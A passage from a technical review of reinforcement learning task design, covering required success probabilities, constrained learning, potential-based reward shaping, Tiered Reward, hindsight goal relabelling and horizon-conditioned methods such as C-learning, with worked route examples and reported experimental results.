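| River | 7 | 23% to 50% | 45% to 61% | 0% to 40% |

The 23% in the river row comes from a map with a strong current, on which the penalty planner saved nothing. The paper's text gives the river range as 42% to 50%, which excludes that map. The new planner solved every instance in under five seconds, even though tracking the cost expanded the largest one from 3,300 states to 1.5 million.

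These savings are hard to interpret as a comparison of how good the planners are, because neither of the other two is designed to minimise the cost of successful runs. Roche and colleagues acknowledge this and say they built their planner because no existing one was designed to do so. The experiments show what an operator gives up by using a planner with a different aim, which matters only to an operator who wants to minimise the cost of successful runs.

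The averages also include floors that hardly anyone would set. On one Tireworld map, S3P's successful runs cost 47.1. The new planner's largest saving on that map was 40%, which brought the cost down to 28.4, but it came with a floor of 0.02 and a policy that fails 98% of the time. An operator who needs 95% reliability should expect much smaller savings than the headline figures, and the table doesn't list the savings at high floors separately.

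### Is a lottery acceptable?

In the two-route example, successful runs are about seven steps shorter on average with the coin toss than with the long route. Whether this saving is legitimate depends on what the 95% requirement was meant to guarantee.

A courier firm with thousands of parcels may care only about its overall record. Half the parcels go by each route, 95% arrive, and the successful deliveries are quicker on average. The firm could get the same figures without tossing a coin by sending every second parcel the long way. It could do better still by reserving the long route for parcels that are hard to replace, if the agent can identify them.

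If the firm promised each customer a 95% chance of delivery, the lottery looks more like a loophole. Every customer has that chance before the toss, but afterwards the firm knows which half of them have a parcel on a route that works 90% of the time. A manager who checked the requirement again at that point would move those parcels to the long route, so every parcel would end up going that way.

If the floor is a promise to each individual, the designer should therefore forbid lotteries between whole plans, or apply the floor to every plan the agent might end up following. This makes the calculation harder, because the planner can no longer mix two policies to meet the floor exactly. The planner may also have to exceed the floor by a wide margin, as it does here.

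### Learning with a required probability

All of this assumes an exact model. An agent that learns by trial and error has to estimate its own success probability before it can tell whether it meets the required minimum. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this. In a reach-avoid task, the agent must reach a target without entering an unsafe state. In the paper's motivating example, a warehouse vehicle has to reach a loading dock without hitting anyone, using as little battery power as possible.

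The RAPCPO algorithm divides the states into two groups. In states where it estimates that the current policy meets the required success probability, it reduces cost while trying to preserve the chance of success. In the other states, it ignores cost and tries to raise that chance. The groups change as the agent improves, so the agent mostly learns to succeed at first and can learn to reduce cost once it is competent.

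The estimate starts from a discounted value, which never exceeds the true success probability but can fall well below it for long tasks. At γ = 0.99, the long route has a value of only 0.818, so it would appear to miss a required success probability of 0.95 even though it is certain to succeed. Pan and colleagues correct for this by dividing by the average of γ^T over successful runs. For the long route, that average is also 0.818, so the estimate becomes 1.

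Some estimates remain inaccurate after the correction. If the designer marks the dead end as unsafe, the method scores a failure as −1 instead of 0, and the estimate for the direct route is 0.8 or less when its real success probability is 0.9. In practice, the agent also has to learn both numbers in the division from limited experience. Pan and colleagues say that the corrected figure is not a certified bound. They prove convergence only to a locally optimal policy for the approximate objective, which may not be the best policy that meets the required success probability.

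RAPCPO was tested on simulated control tasks, two of which added random noise to the agent's actions. It generally reached the target more often than the alternatives, and at a lower cost. On a hopping robot with noisy actions, its average cost over all runs was 43, compared with 57 for Sauté, the lowest-cost alternative. Sauté's low cost is partly misleading, because its figures imply that it succeeded in fewer than half its runs.

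Two features of the comparison favoured RAPCPO. Several of the other methods need a cost budget, which Pan and colleagues set to the average cost RAPCPO had achieved. The other methods also maximised a shaped reward for progress, because they could not take a required probability directly. Failed runs kept adding cost until the time limit, so low-cost failures like those in Roche and colleagues' example could not lower any method's average cost.

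The main experiments set the required probability at 0.5, and the trained agents succeeded in roughly 78% to 94% of runs. That meets the requirement but hardly tests whether an agent can match a chosen success rate. When Pan and colleagues varied the requirement for the hopping robot, a value of 0 produced an agent that barely moved. Values from 0.1 to 0.7 all gave high success rates with moderate effort. From 0.8 upwards, effort rose sharply while success improved very little. A designer who entered 0.3 would not get an agent that saves effort by succeeding only 30% of the time. In these experiments, the required probability behaved much like another weight, although its exact value mattered less than that of a failure penalty.

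### Searching for weights that work

The best evidence that constraints can reduce tuning comes from experiments on video game characters. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to reach a goal location while obeying up to three rules. The rules were to look at a marker 90% of the time, stay out of lava 99% of the time and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time.

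They first tried the ordinary method, subtracting a penalty whenever the agent broke a rule. They tested every combination of seven sizes for each penalty, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward.

| Rules | Training runs | Runs that obeyed the rules and did well at the task |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Many |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

If the penalties were too small, the agent ignored the rules, and if they were too large, it neglected the goal. The search found no good combination in 343 runs of three million steps each, about a billion steps of experience in total. A finer grid or longer training might have found one.

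Roy and colleagues then gave the agent the required frequencies and let multipliers set the penalties during training. This works smoothly only if the designer knows what limit is sensible. In some earlier work, researchers first had to train an unconstrained agent to find the typical range of costs. Roy and colleagues avoided that step by using only yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the agent is in lava. The limit then applies to the share of time the condition holds, which a person can choose without knowing the scale of the reward.

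The agent met the limit and reached the goal when it had one rule at a time, but with five rules at once it met all the limits and never learned to reach the goal. It had settled on trivial behaviour that broke no rules, and any step towards the goal would have broken some. So Roy and colleagues added a sixth requirement, that the agent reach the goal in 99% of runs. The agent then broke some rules early in training, learned to reach the goal and later brought its behaviour within the limits.

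Learning was faster still when the multiplier for the success requirement also increased the weight on the main reward, which included points for progress. The final method also worked with four rules on a much larger map, though training took up to 50 million steps.

These experiments bear only indirectly on speed, because the rules concerned how the agent behaved on the way to the goal and none of them set a completion time. The 99% requirement does carry over, since it sets a minimum success probability. Without it, the agent gave success a lower priority than everything else and never got to pursuing it.

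In his doctoral thesis, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Roy (2024) recommends constraints as the default way to specify a task. He concedes that each training run takes longer, because the multipliers need time to settle, and that some aims don't fit a yes-or-no condition. In his experience, the designer more than makes up the time by going through fewer versions of the reward. That seems right for tasks with several requirements. The case for constraints is weaker when there is only one requirement, since many of the seven penalties in the simplest search worked well.

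### When the agent cannot meet the floor

Suppose the long route is closed and the floor is still 0.95. The agent can do no better than 0.9, so it falls short by 0.05 in every round and the multiplier rises forever. This does not harm an exact planner, which gives more and more weight to success and ends up maximising success probability. It could also calculate the highest available probability beforehand and report that the floor is out of reach. Roche and colleagues' algorithm requires a floor below that maximum, so it assumes that someone has already done this calculation.

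A multiplier that keeps growing can ruin a learning agent's training. Roy and colleagues showed this by training an agent for 7.5 million steps under an impossible rule, never to touch the ground, and then replacing the rule with a feasible one. The multiplier grew until the updates became enormous, the agent's value estimates diverged and its performance collapsed. They prevented this by rescaling the weights on the rules and the main reward so that they always add up to 1. An unmet rule can still dominate the others, but the updates no longer grow without limit.

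Rescaling keeps training stable but doesn't show what went wrong. If a learner still misses its floor after a million steps, the requirement may be impossible or the learner may need more practice, and the multiplier rises in both cases. Someone has to decide beforehand what the agent should do while it is missing the floor. RAPCPO's rule is to raise the success probability as far as possible and disregard cost. That suits a rescue drone, which should still try when it can't reach 95%. A car that can't reach its required level of safety should probably not set off, and the designer would have to specify that separately.

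### Who chooses the number

Roche and colleagues let the human operator set the minimum success probability. This is one of the main attractions of using a required probability, because a customer, manager or regulator can argue about "95% of deliveries" in a way they cannot argue about a reward bonus of 150. Roy likewise wants people without technical training to help specify what an agent should do.

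A success-probability floor can be easy to state and still be a poor choice. The multiplier helps an operator judge the choice because it measures how much time a higher floor adds. In the two-route example, a multiplier of 150 means that raising the floor by one percentage point adds 1.5 steps to the average run. If the long route takes 200 steps, the same change adds 19.5. An operator who set the floor at 0.95 expecting the smaller increase may want to reconsider after seeing the larger one. GUBS partly avoids this problem by limiting how much delay can count, but it doesn't let the operator specify a probability.

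A floor also doesn't reward a plan for exceeding it. Suppose the floor is 0.9. The direct route just meets it and takes 5 steps when it succeeds, while a new route takes 6 steps and always succeeds. The planner still chooses the direct route, which fails one time in ten, to save one step. Nearly every operator would pick the new route if they saw the two side by side. Operators can see such choices by running Roche and colleagues' planner with a range of floors, which gives the lowest conditional cost at each level of success. They can then set the floor where a little more time makes success much more likely.

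## Does a plain completion reward work better than a shaped one?

A plain completion reward gives an agent nothing to learn from until it first reaches the goal. An untrained agent that moves forward or back at random along the 20-step route needs about 400 steps to get there. If every wrong move sent it back to the start, it would need about 2 million. Designers therefore often add rewards for progress, such as a point for every step closer to the goal. This is called reward shaping, and it can change which policy is best.

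### Stopping just short of the goal

Suppose the agent earns 1 point for each step towards the goal, nothing for a step away from it, and 10 points for arriving. With γ = 0.99, walking straight to the goal along the 20-step route gives a discounted return of about 26 points. An agent that walks to one step short of the goal and then moves back and forth forever gets about 58, because it keeps earning a point on every second step, so the best policy under this reward never reaches the goal.

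A goal bonus above about 49 would make the agent finish, but at γ = 0.999 it would have to exceed about 499. With no discount and a limit of 1,000 steps, no bonus would make the agent hurry. If the agent can see the time, its best policy is to go back and forth for 980 steps and then reach the goal on the last step allowed.

Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 when they trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded progress towards the goal, and the agent learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward on each lap.

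### Potential-based shaping

The circles pay because the agent keeps the points it earned for progress when it turns back. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a remedy. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is a rough guess at how promising the state is. Each step from s to s′ then earns an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a run of T steps from s₀ to s_T, the extra rewards add up to

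[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γ^T × Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain. The total is −Φ(s₀) if the run ends at a state with zero potential, or if it is endless with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, because γ^T shrinks to zero. Every policy starts from s₀, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that this preserves the order of all policies, including which one is best.

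The designer's trade-off between success and time therefore stays the same, including any mistake in it. With a goal bonus of 100 and a step cost of 1, the direct route has an expected return of 85 and the long route 80. If the starting state has a potential of 50, and the goal and the dead end have none, shaping lowers both returns by 50, to 35 and 30. The agent may learn faster, but it still learns to take the direct route, which fails one time in ten.

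Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of added reward is safe in every environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that potentials are still the only option even when the best policy only has to stay the same in a much smaller set of environments. A designer needs to know something about the particular environment to be sure that any other progress reward is harmless.

The guarantee covers potentials that stay fixed. Many recent systems revise their progress rewards during training, for example as value estimates improve or as people give new feedback. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, compares twelve families of adaptive methods and finds that it is still unclear how the speed of reward changes relates to the stability of learning. Other researchers have tried to convert arbitrary training bonuses into potentials.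 According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), later work showed that one such conversion could still change the best policy.

### Potentials at the end of a run

The potential of the last state affects the shaped return because no later step subtracts it. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two goals. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If the start state has zero potential and there is no discounting, the shaped returns are 1,000 and 110, so the agent chooses the goal with no reward. Setting the potential of both goals to zero solves this.

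The potential of a dead end needs the same care. With a goal bonus of 200, the direct route returns 175 on average and the long route 180, so the agent should take the long one. Now suppose the designer bases potentials on distance and gives the dead end a potential of 60 because it is close to the goal. If the start and the goal have zero potential, a run that ends in the dead end earns an extra 60 points. This raises the direct route's average to 181, and the agent takes it instead.

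Training cut-offs also stop runs at states with arbitrary potentials. A designer can treat the last potential as zero wherever the run stops, but *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that, if only the goal earns a reward, this gives every run that misses the goal the same return, however close it came. The paper instead keeps the last potential to speed up learning, although this may change the best policy.

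In principle, bootstrapping at the cut-off avoids the choice. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) explains that shaping lowers the true value of every state by that state's potential. An agent that adds the shaped value of the last state to its return therefore cancels the leftover potential.

### Why a step cost speeds up learning

Shaping need not contain information about where the goal is. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial estimates include the potentials. A potential is in effect a first guess that experience gradually corrects.

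The familiar reward of −1 per step until the goal is a completion reward with potential-based shaping, provided that the cost continues forever after a failure. Suppose γ = 0.95, the completion reward is 19, and the potential is 20 everywhere except at the goal, where it is zero. An ordinary step then earns 0.95 × 20 − 20 = −1, and the step into the goal earns 19 − 20 = −1.

Wiewiora's result implies that a learner starting with estimates of zero under the step penalty behaves like one starting with estimates of 20 under the completion reward. No action can return more than 19, so every action the learner tries is worse than estimated, and it moves on to actions it hasn't tried. A learner that starts from zero under the completion reward has no such reason to explore and wanders at random.

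An agent can learn much faster with a penalty for each step than with a reward only at the goal. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) describes a 1993 analysis by Koenig and Simmons of Q-learning in deterministic tasks. With initial estimates of zero and a reward only at the goal, learning time can grow exponentially with the number of states. With a penalty for each step, it grows at most in proportion to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. Sowerby and colleagues confirmed the penalty's advantage in a chain of 60 states, where the agent has to get from one end to the other.

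### Which progress rewards help

Sowerby and colleagues looked for other properties that make a reward easy to learn from. One is the action gap, the difference in value between the best and second-best actions. A larger gap makes errors in the agent's estimates less likely to hide the best action. In the 60-state chain, the gap was about 0.002 under the goal reward and 0.049 under the step cost. Another property is how far ahead the agent must look. To measure this, they found the lowest discount factor at which the intended policy was still the best under each reward. Agents tended to learn faster from rewards for which this discount factor was lower.

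Rewarding subgoals had mixed results. When every third state in the chain was a subgoal with a penalty of −0.7 instead of −1, the agent learned more slowly than it did with only a step penalty and a goal reward. It learned significantly faster when the subgoal rewards increased closer to the goal. Results also varied when every state had a reward, and a reward function chosen for its tiny action gap performed much worse than one designed for speed.

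They found the good rewards with an optimisation that needs the intended policy as an input. This makes their method useful for studying rewards but impractical for someone who doesn't yet know how to solve the task. Most of their tests used only Q-learning.

### Robot arms that learn from −1 per step

Researchers often avoid a bare step cost because they expect it to be too hard to learn from. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, tested that belief on a simulated arm with two joints, which had to move its fingertip to a target and stay there. They compared three rewards:

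| Reward | Each step | Run ends |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding | +1 inside the target, otherwise minus the distance to it | After 1,000 steps |
| Contact | +1 inside the target, otherwise 0 | After 1,000 steps |
| Minimum-time | −1 | When the fingertip reaches the target and almost stops |

Thirty agents trained with each reward on an easy version of the task with a large target and a hard version with a small one. Learning was fastest with the guiding reward, and slowest and most variable with the minimum-time reward. But after training, the minimum-time agents reached the target about three times as fast on the easy version and twice as fast on the hard one, and stayed inside it longer. When scored on the guiding reward, they matched the agents trained on it in the easy version and beat them in the hard one.

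The contact reward should have led to almost the same behaviour as the minimum-time reward. All the agents used γ = 0.99. At that discount, an arm that reaches the target after T steps and stays there forever earns about 100 × γ^T under the contact reward, and 100 less than that under the minimum-time reward. The two rewards therefore rank arrival times identically. The gap in performance probably comes from differences in training. Under the contact reward, an agent that has found the target spends the rest of its 1,000 steps there, while a minimum-time run ends on arrival and lets the agent practise reaching the target again. The minimum-time agents also had to slow down to finish a run, which would have helped them stay in the target when tested.

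Vasan and colleagues stopped the training time limit from acting as a hidden penalty for failure. When time ran out, they moved the arm to a new starting position but kept the same target and continued counting time against the agent, including a penalty for the time taken to reset. With a limit of 100 steps and a reset penalty of 20, an agent that timed out three times and then reached the target in 25 steps scored −385. A designer can then change the limit to help the agent explore without changing the task much.

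They also found a way to predict whether training would work. Before training, they let the agent act at random for 20,000 steps and counted how often it reached the goal. In simulation, agents that reached it more often at first learned better. From these results they chose a threshold of 10 hits, then set up four real robots, which had to learn from camera images, to exceed it:

| Robot | Goal | Average hits in 20,000 random steps | Training steps |
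|---|---|---|---|
| Franka arm | Bring its camera close to a bean bag | 13.0 | 60,000 |
| Create, a wheeled robot | Drive up to a green sticky note | 18.8 | 100,000 |
| UR5 arm | Move to a red blob on a screen | 14.4 | 100,000 |
| Vector, a small wheeled robot | Find its charger | 11.0 | 160,000 |

All four learned their tasks. The cut-off affected the hit rate. The Franka arm's average fell from 13.0 to 7.8 when it had 750 steps per attempt instead of 150. Longer attempts give the agent more time to reach the target, but also more time to get stuck away from it.

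The advantage was smaller on real robots. On the two where Vasan and colleagues compared the rewards, the minimum-time policies were only marginally faster than policies trained with a guiding reward, though they held the target longer. All four robots passed the 10-hit threshold, so the tests don't show whether a robot below it would have failed.

These tasks also have no dead ends, because an arm that misses the target can always try again. The results support using −1 per step to get fast behaviour in such tasks, but they provide little evidence about cases like the two-route example.

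### Tiered Reward

Zhou, Sundara Raman and colleagues (2024), in *Tiered Reward*, study tasks where the agent can fail permanently. They rule out only dominated policies, so they don't have to decide how much success probability to trade for speed. One policy dominates another if, at every time step, it is at least as likely to have reached the goal and no more likely to have entered an obstacle, and at some time step it is strictly better on at least one of these. A policy that no other policy dominates is Pareto-optimal.

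In the basic version, states belong to one of three tiers: obstacles, ordinary states and goals. The rewards must satisfy

r_obstacle < r_ordinary / (1 − γ) < r_goal

The middle term is the value of staying in ordinary states forever. Zhou and colleagues prove that the best policy under any reward of this form is Pareto-optimal in every environment. Under the inequality, reaching the goal later always lowers a run's return, while reaching an obstacle later raises it. A policy that dominated the best one would reach goals sooner and obstacles later, so it would have a higher return, which is impossible.

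Putting the three rewards in the right order isn't enough to avoid a dominated policy. Zhou and colleagues drew 1,000 random reward functions for a small grid with a goal and lava, always giving lava the lowest reward and the goal the highest, and 90.5% of them led to a dominated policy.

Tiered Reward does not determine which of the two routes the agent takes, because neither dominates the other. The direct route is more likely to reach the goal by step 5, with a probability of 0.9, but only the long route always avoids failure. With γ = 0.99, a goal reward of 0 and a reward of −1 for ordinary states, Tiered Reward allows any obstacle reward below −100. The agent takes the direct route at −101 and the long one at −200, switching at about −140, so the designer still has to tune the failure penalty.

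A designer can also add tiers for subgoals. Each tier's reward must then be less than 1 / (1 − γ) times the reward of the tier above, with no reward above zero. In experiments with Q-learning and with PPO, agents learned faster from Tiered Reward than from a step cost with a goal reward of 1. Adding more tiers often sped up learning further, but at γ = 0.99 the range of rewards becomes very large. In one of the paper's examples with nine tiers, the lowest reward is about −505 trillion, and after rescaling to between −1 and 0 the upper tiers are almost indistinguishable. Zhou and colleagues used γ = 0.5 to reduce this problem when they compared numbers of tiers. Even so, in a grid with four rooms, going beyond five tiers slowed learning.

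Subgoal tiers carry a risk that the three-tier theorem doesn't cover. Suppose a delivery robot's tiers depend on straight-line distance, and the robot enters a courtyard that is close to the customer's door but fenced off from it. With γ = 0.9, it gets −1 per step in the courtyard and −11 per step in the street. Staying in the courtyard forever gives a discounted total of −10, so going back to the street for one step is worse, and the robot never delivers the parcel. The designer has to be sure that a higher tier really is closer to success.

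The experiments also show that potential-based shaping can slow learning. Zhou and colleagues used the tier rewards as potentials and added the resulting shaping reward to the step cost. Because those potentials are negative, the agent earned a positive shaping reward for staying in the same tier. At γ = 0.9, the agent earns 10 points for each step it stays in a state with a potential of −100. The best policy stays the same, but initial estimates of zero are no longer optimistic, so the agent no longer seeks out untried actions. In one grid it learned orders of magnitude more slowly than with the step cost alone.

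### Rewards tuned by trial and error

Most designers don't use any of these methods. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

Booth and colleagues studied the consequences in a small grid containing food and water. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can't eat while thirsty. Its task is to avoid hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible. A reward for this task assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The researchers trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did the task. The ranking at γ = 0.99 was almost unrelated to the ranking at γ = 0.8, with a correlation of 0.07 on a scale where 1 means the same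 order. Changing the algorithm had a similar effect in most comparisons.

Fast learning may therefore depend on the pairing of a reward with an algorithm, which is a reason for caution about Sowerby and colleagues' advice. In one of these tests, the plain task reward was the best of 107 rewards for two of the four algorithms.

They then gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning an hour to train the best agent they could. All the available algorithms could learn from the plain task reward, but 97% of the participants shaped it. 53% of participants submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task in at least one layout of the grid. Most of these rewards worked when the food and water were close together and failed when they were far apart. Among the participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 68% had earlier tried a reward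 that did much better with at least one standard algorithm.

The most common mistake was to score each situation by how good it seemed. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though each number looks reasonable. Doing so earns 0.3 on every step and avoids the penalties for thirst. This is the same kind of failure as stopping just short of the goal.

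Most participants were students, and the study used one simple task, so the percentages may not carry over to professional teams. A harder task might lead to more errors, but people with more than an hour would have more chances to notice them.

### When plain rewards fail

A plain completion reward is a poor choice when the agent almost never succeeds by chance. When a language model is trained with GRPO, for example, and every sampled answer to a question is wrong, all the answers earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question. A step cost helps an agent explore a grid where it can keep track of what it has tried, but it helps less in a space too large to search.

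Designers can often make success more common without rewarding progress. They can start with a policy that already succeeds occasionally, or change the training cut-off, as Vasan and colleagues did. Vasan and colleagues also trained two of their robot arms with a curriculum. They first counted an arm as having arrived when it was still some distance from the target, then required it to get closer. The reward stayed at −1 per step throughout, and the curriculum ended with the intended task.

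If the agent still rarely succeeds, potential-based shaping is the safest progress reward, provided every state where the task ends has zero potential. It works well only if the designer knows roughly which states are promising. A potential based on straight-line distance would also draw the delivery robot into the fenced courtyard, but only until the robot learned from experience that the courtyard is a dead end.

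## Can relabelled goals or formal specifications replace the reward?

An agent that rarely succeeds by chance can learn from the outcomes it does reach by treating them as if they had been its goals. A designer can also write the task as a logical formula and have software turn it into a reward. Both methods reduce the work of designing a reward, but the designer still has to weigh success against time when choosing a horizon, a set of reward values or a discount factor.

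### Learning from missed goals

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. An ordinary learning algorithm would treat the shot as a failure and learn little from it. But the shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so it shows how to hit that spot.

To learn from such shots, the agent needs a goal-conditioned policy, which takes the goal as an input along with the current state. Training then has five steps:

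1. The training program picks a goal, and the agent tries to reach it.
2. The program stores every step of the run with that goal and the reward earned, which is −1 for each step until the goal.
3. It picks a different goal that the run did reach, such as the final state, and recalculates the rewards for that goal.
4. It stores the same steps again with the new goal and rewards.
5. The agent learns from a random sample of all the stored steps.

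Relabelling works because the goal influences which actions the agent chooses but not what those actions do. The method requires an algorithm, such as Q-learning, that can learn from actions chosen by a different policy.

Andrychowicz and colleagues tested relabelling on a row of bits, where the agent flips one bit per step to match a target pattern. With 40 bits there are about a trillion patterns, so an untrained agent would almost never find the right one. Their algorithm handled 13 bits without relabelling and 50 with it. They also trained a simulated robot arm to push, slide and lift objects, and relabelling worked better with the plain reward than with a shaped one.

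Relabelling helps the agent learn from a reward but doesn't change which policy is best under it. With a penalty of −1 per step and γ = 0.99, a perfect learner would still take the direct route and fail one time in ten.

### Imitating relabelled runs

*Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) goes further and trains an agent without estimating rewards. Its method, GCSL (goal-conditioned supervised learning), treats every run as an expert demonstration of how to reach the states it visited. If the agent took action a in state s and h steps later was in state g, the program records that a is the right action in s when the goal is g and h steps remain. A run of 50 steps provides 1,225 such examples. The agent learns to imitate them, collects new runs and repeats the process.

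Whether relabelled runs are good examples depends on the aim. Suppose a robot wanders for 20 steps and ends up in a kitchen five steps from where it started. Its run is a perfect demonstration of how to be in the kitchen at step 20, but a poor one of how to get there quickly. Ghosh and colleagues therefore define success as being at the goal when the horizon ends, and point out that relabelled runs are optimal for this aim but not for minimising time. Their definition is equivalent to on-time arrival if the agent can stay at the goal once it gets there.

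The policy that imitates the data best provably also has the highest success probability, provided that each action has only one possible result and the data include every action. If an action was part of a run that reached the goal in h steps, the goal must be reachable in h steps after that action. An agent that chooses only such actions therefore keeps the goal within reach until it arrives.

This argument fails when actions have uncertain results. Suppose the agent collects data by taking each of the two routes half the time, with a horizon of 20. Out of 100 runs, about 45 reach the goal by the direct route and 50 by the long one. The program relabels the other five as demonstrations of how to reach the dead end. An agent that imitates the 95 runs that reached the goal takes the direct route 47% of the time, so its success probability rises only from 95% to 95.3%. After 20 rounds, each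 using only fresh data, it would still take the direct route 11% of the time.

Another theorem by Ghosh and colleagues allows for uncertain results, but its lower bound on the success probability is weak. The bound includes a subtracted term of 4T(T − 1)α², where T is the horizon and α is the largest difference between the new policy's action probabilities and those of the policy that collected the data. With T = 50 and α = 0.01, this term is 0.98, almost the full range of a probability.

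In experiments by Ghosh and colleagues, GCSL ended at least as close to the goal as the best alternative on most of five simulated control tasks. It also took fairly direct paths, although its objective doesn't favour them. They suggest the paths were direct because a single neural network had to handle every time horizon.

Later tests were less favourable. *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective* (2022) found that hindsight replay could still outperform GCSL, and that adding blind imitation to hindsight replay made it worse. In *GCHR* (2025), methods based only on self-imitation were highly sensitive to noise added to a robot arm's actions. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (2022) calls such methods outcome-conditioned behavioural cloning.

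### A horizon that the user can change

Naderian, Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues (2020), in *C-Learning*, train an agent to estimate its chance of success for every horizon. C(s, a, g, h) is the probability of reaching goal g from state s within h steps if the agent takes action a and then acts optimally. It is 1 if the agent is already at the goal, and 0 if it is elsewhere with no steps left. Otherwise

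C(s, a, g, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × the maximum over a′ of C(s′, a′, g, h − 1)

This is the backward calculation for deadlines, with the goal as an extra input. The agent estimates C from relabelled experience, so it doesn't need a model.

After training, the user can choose between speed and reliability without changing the reward or retraining. At the fork between the two routes, setting a horizon of 5 gives the direct route, and setting 20 gives the long one.

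A user who doesn't know which horizon to choose can set a threshold α instead. The agent then uses the shortest horizon that gives at least α times the best available success probability. With α = 0.9 it takes the direct route, and with α = 0.95 it takes the long one. The constant K in GUBS also fixes a share of the best available probability.

The threshold does not limit the total risk if the agent recalculates its horizon at every step, as the formula of Naderian and colleagues allows. On a journey with five forks like this one, an agent with α = 0.9 may accept a 10% risk at each fork, because each new calculation leaves out the risks already taken. If it takes the direct route at all five, its chance of success is only 59%. Setting the horizon once at the start and counting it down avoids this.

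Naderian and colleagues showed the trade-off on a small frozen lake, where the agent sometimes slips sideways and can fall into holes. With a horizon of 6, their agent took the short path past the holes, and with a horizon of 24 it went around them. Hindsight replay and GCSL each learned a single path, and GCSL's was the risky one. This surprised them because Ghosh and colleagues had intended GCSL's objective to favour safe paths. One possible reason, based on the two-route calculation, is that imitation reduces the use of a risky route only slowly.

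They also compared the methods on three harder tasks, averaging over five training runs. The step counts include only successful runs.

| Task | Method | Success rate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with limited steering | C-learning | 86.2% | 16.5 |
| Car with limited steering | GCSL | 79.7% | 32.6 |
| Car with limited steering | Hindsight replay | 51.3% | 20.1 |
| Robot arm, lifting a block | C-learning | 99.3% | 8.5 |
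| Robot arm, lifting a block | Hindsight replay | 98.3% | 8.9 |
| Robot hand, turning a pen | C-learning | 39.8% | 7.7 |
| Robot hand, turning a pen | Hindsight replay | 22.0% | 15.0 |

GCSL's successful car journeys were about twice as long as C-learning's, so the direct paths that Ghosh and colleagues saw are not guaranteed.

Part of C-learning's advantage may come from a larger action gap, which makes estimation errors less harmful. Suppose a goal is five steps away, and a wrong first step adds two more. With a discounted completion reward at γ = 0.99, the mistake lowers the value from 0.951 to 0.932. With a horizon of 5, it lowers C from 1 to 0.

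These results support C-learning as a way to reach goals. The evidence that users can choose between speed and reliability is more limited, because it comes from one grid of 35 squares.

### Learning the distribution of arrival times

Many goal-conditioned agents still learn a single discounted value for each goal. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) notes that researchers interpret it as either the expected number of steps to the goal or a scaled probability. When an agent can fail, the value mixes the two. At γ = 0.99, the direct route has a value of 0.856, which is between the values of routes certain to succeed in 15 steps and in 16 steps.

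*SUN* (2026) derives a guarantee about arrival by a given step from the discounted value V. A run that arrives after step n adds at most γ^(n+1) to the average, so

P(T ≤ n) ≥ (V − γ^(n+1)) / (1 − γ^(n+1))

For the long route at γ = 0.99, this guarantees only a 4% chance of arriving within 20 steps and a 79% chance within 200 steps, although the agent always arrives at step 20. A discounted value is therefore a poor substitute for learning the probability of arriving within each time limit.

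*Survival Reinforcement Learning* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard et al., 2026) trains a network to predict T, the step at which the agent reaches the goal. For each step t, the network estimates the probability that the agent arrives at that step, given that it hasn't arrived earlier. Multiplying the probabilities of not arriving at each step up to t gives P(T > t), the probability that the agent has not arrived by step t. If a training run is cut off before the agent reaches the goal, the program records only that the agent had not arrived by that step, so the cut-off does not count as permanent failure.

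The agent then maximises

−Σ γ^t × P(T > t)

This is a discounted step cost that continues after a failure, so it ranks policies in the same order as a discounted completion reward. The network's estimates could be used to answer questions about any deadline, but γ still makes the agent prefer haste.

Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues found another problem with rewarding the earliest possible arrival. A simulated humanoid lunged at its target and fell over when it got there, and a robot arm overshot. They therefore counted the goal as reached only after the agent had stayed there for several steps in a row. With this change, agents trained with their method spent two to eight times as long at the goal as those trained with the leading alternative on long walking tasks, and about as long on object-handling tasks. The designer has to choose the number of steps.

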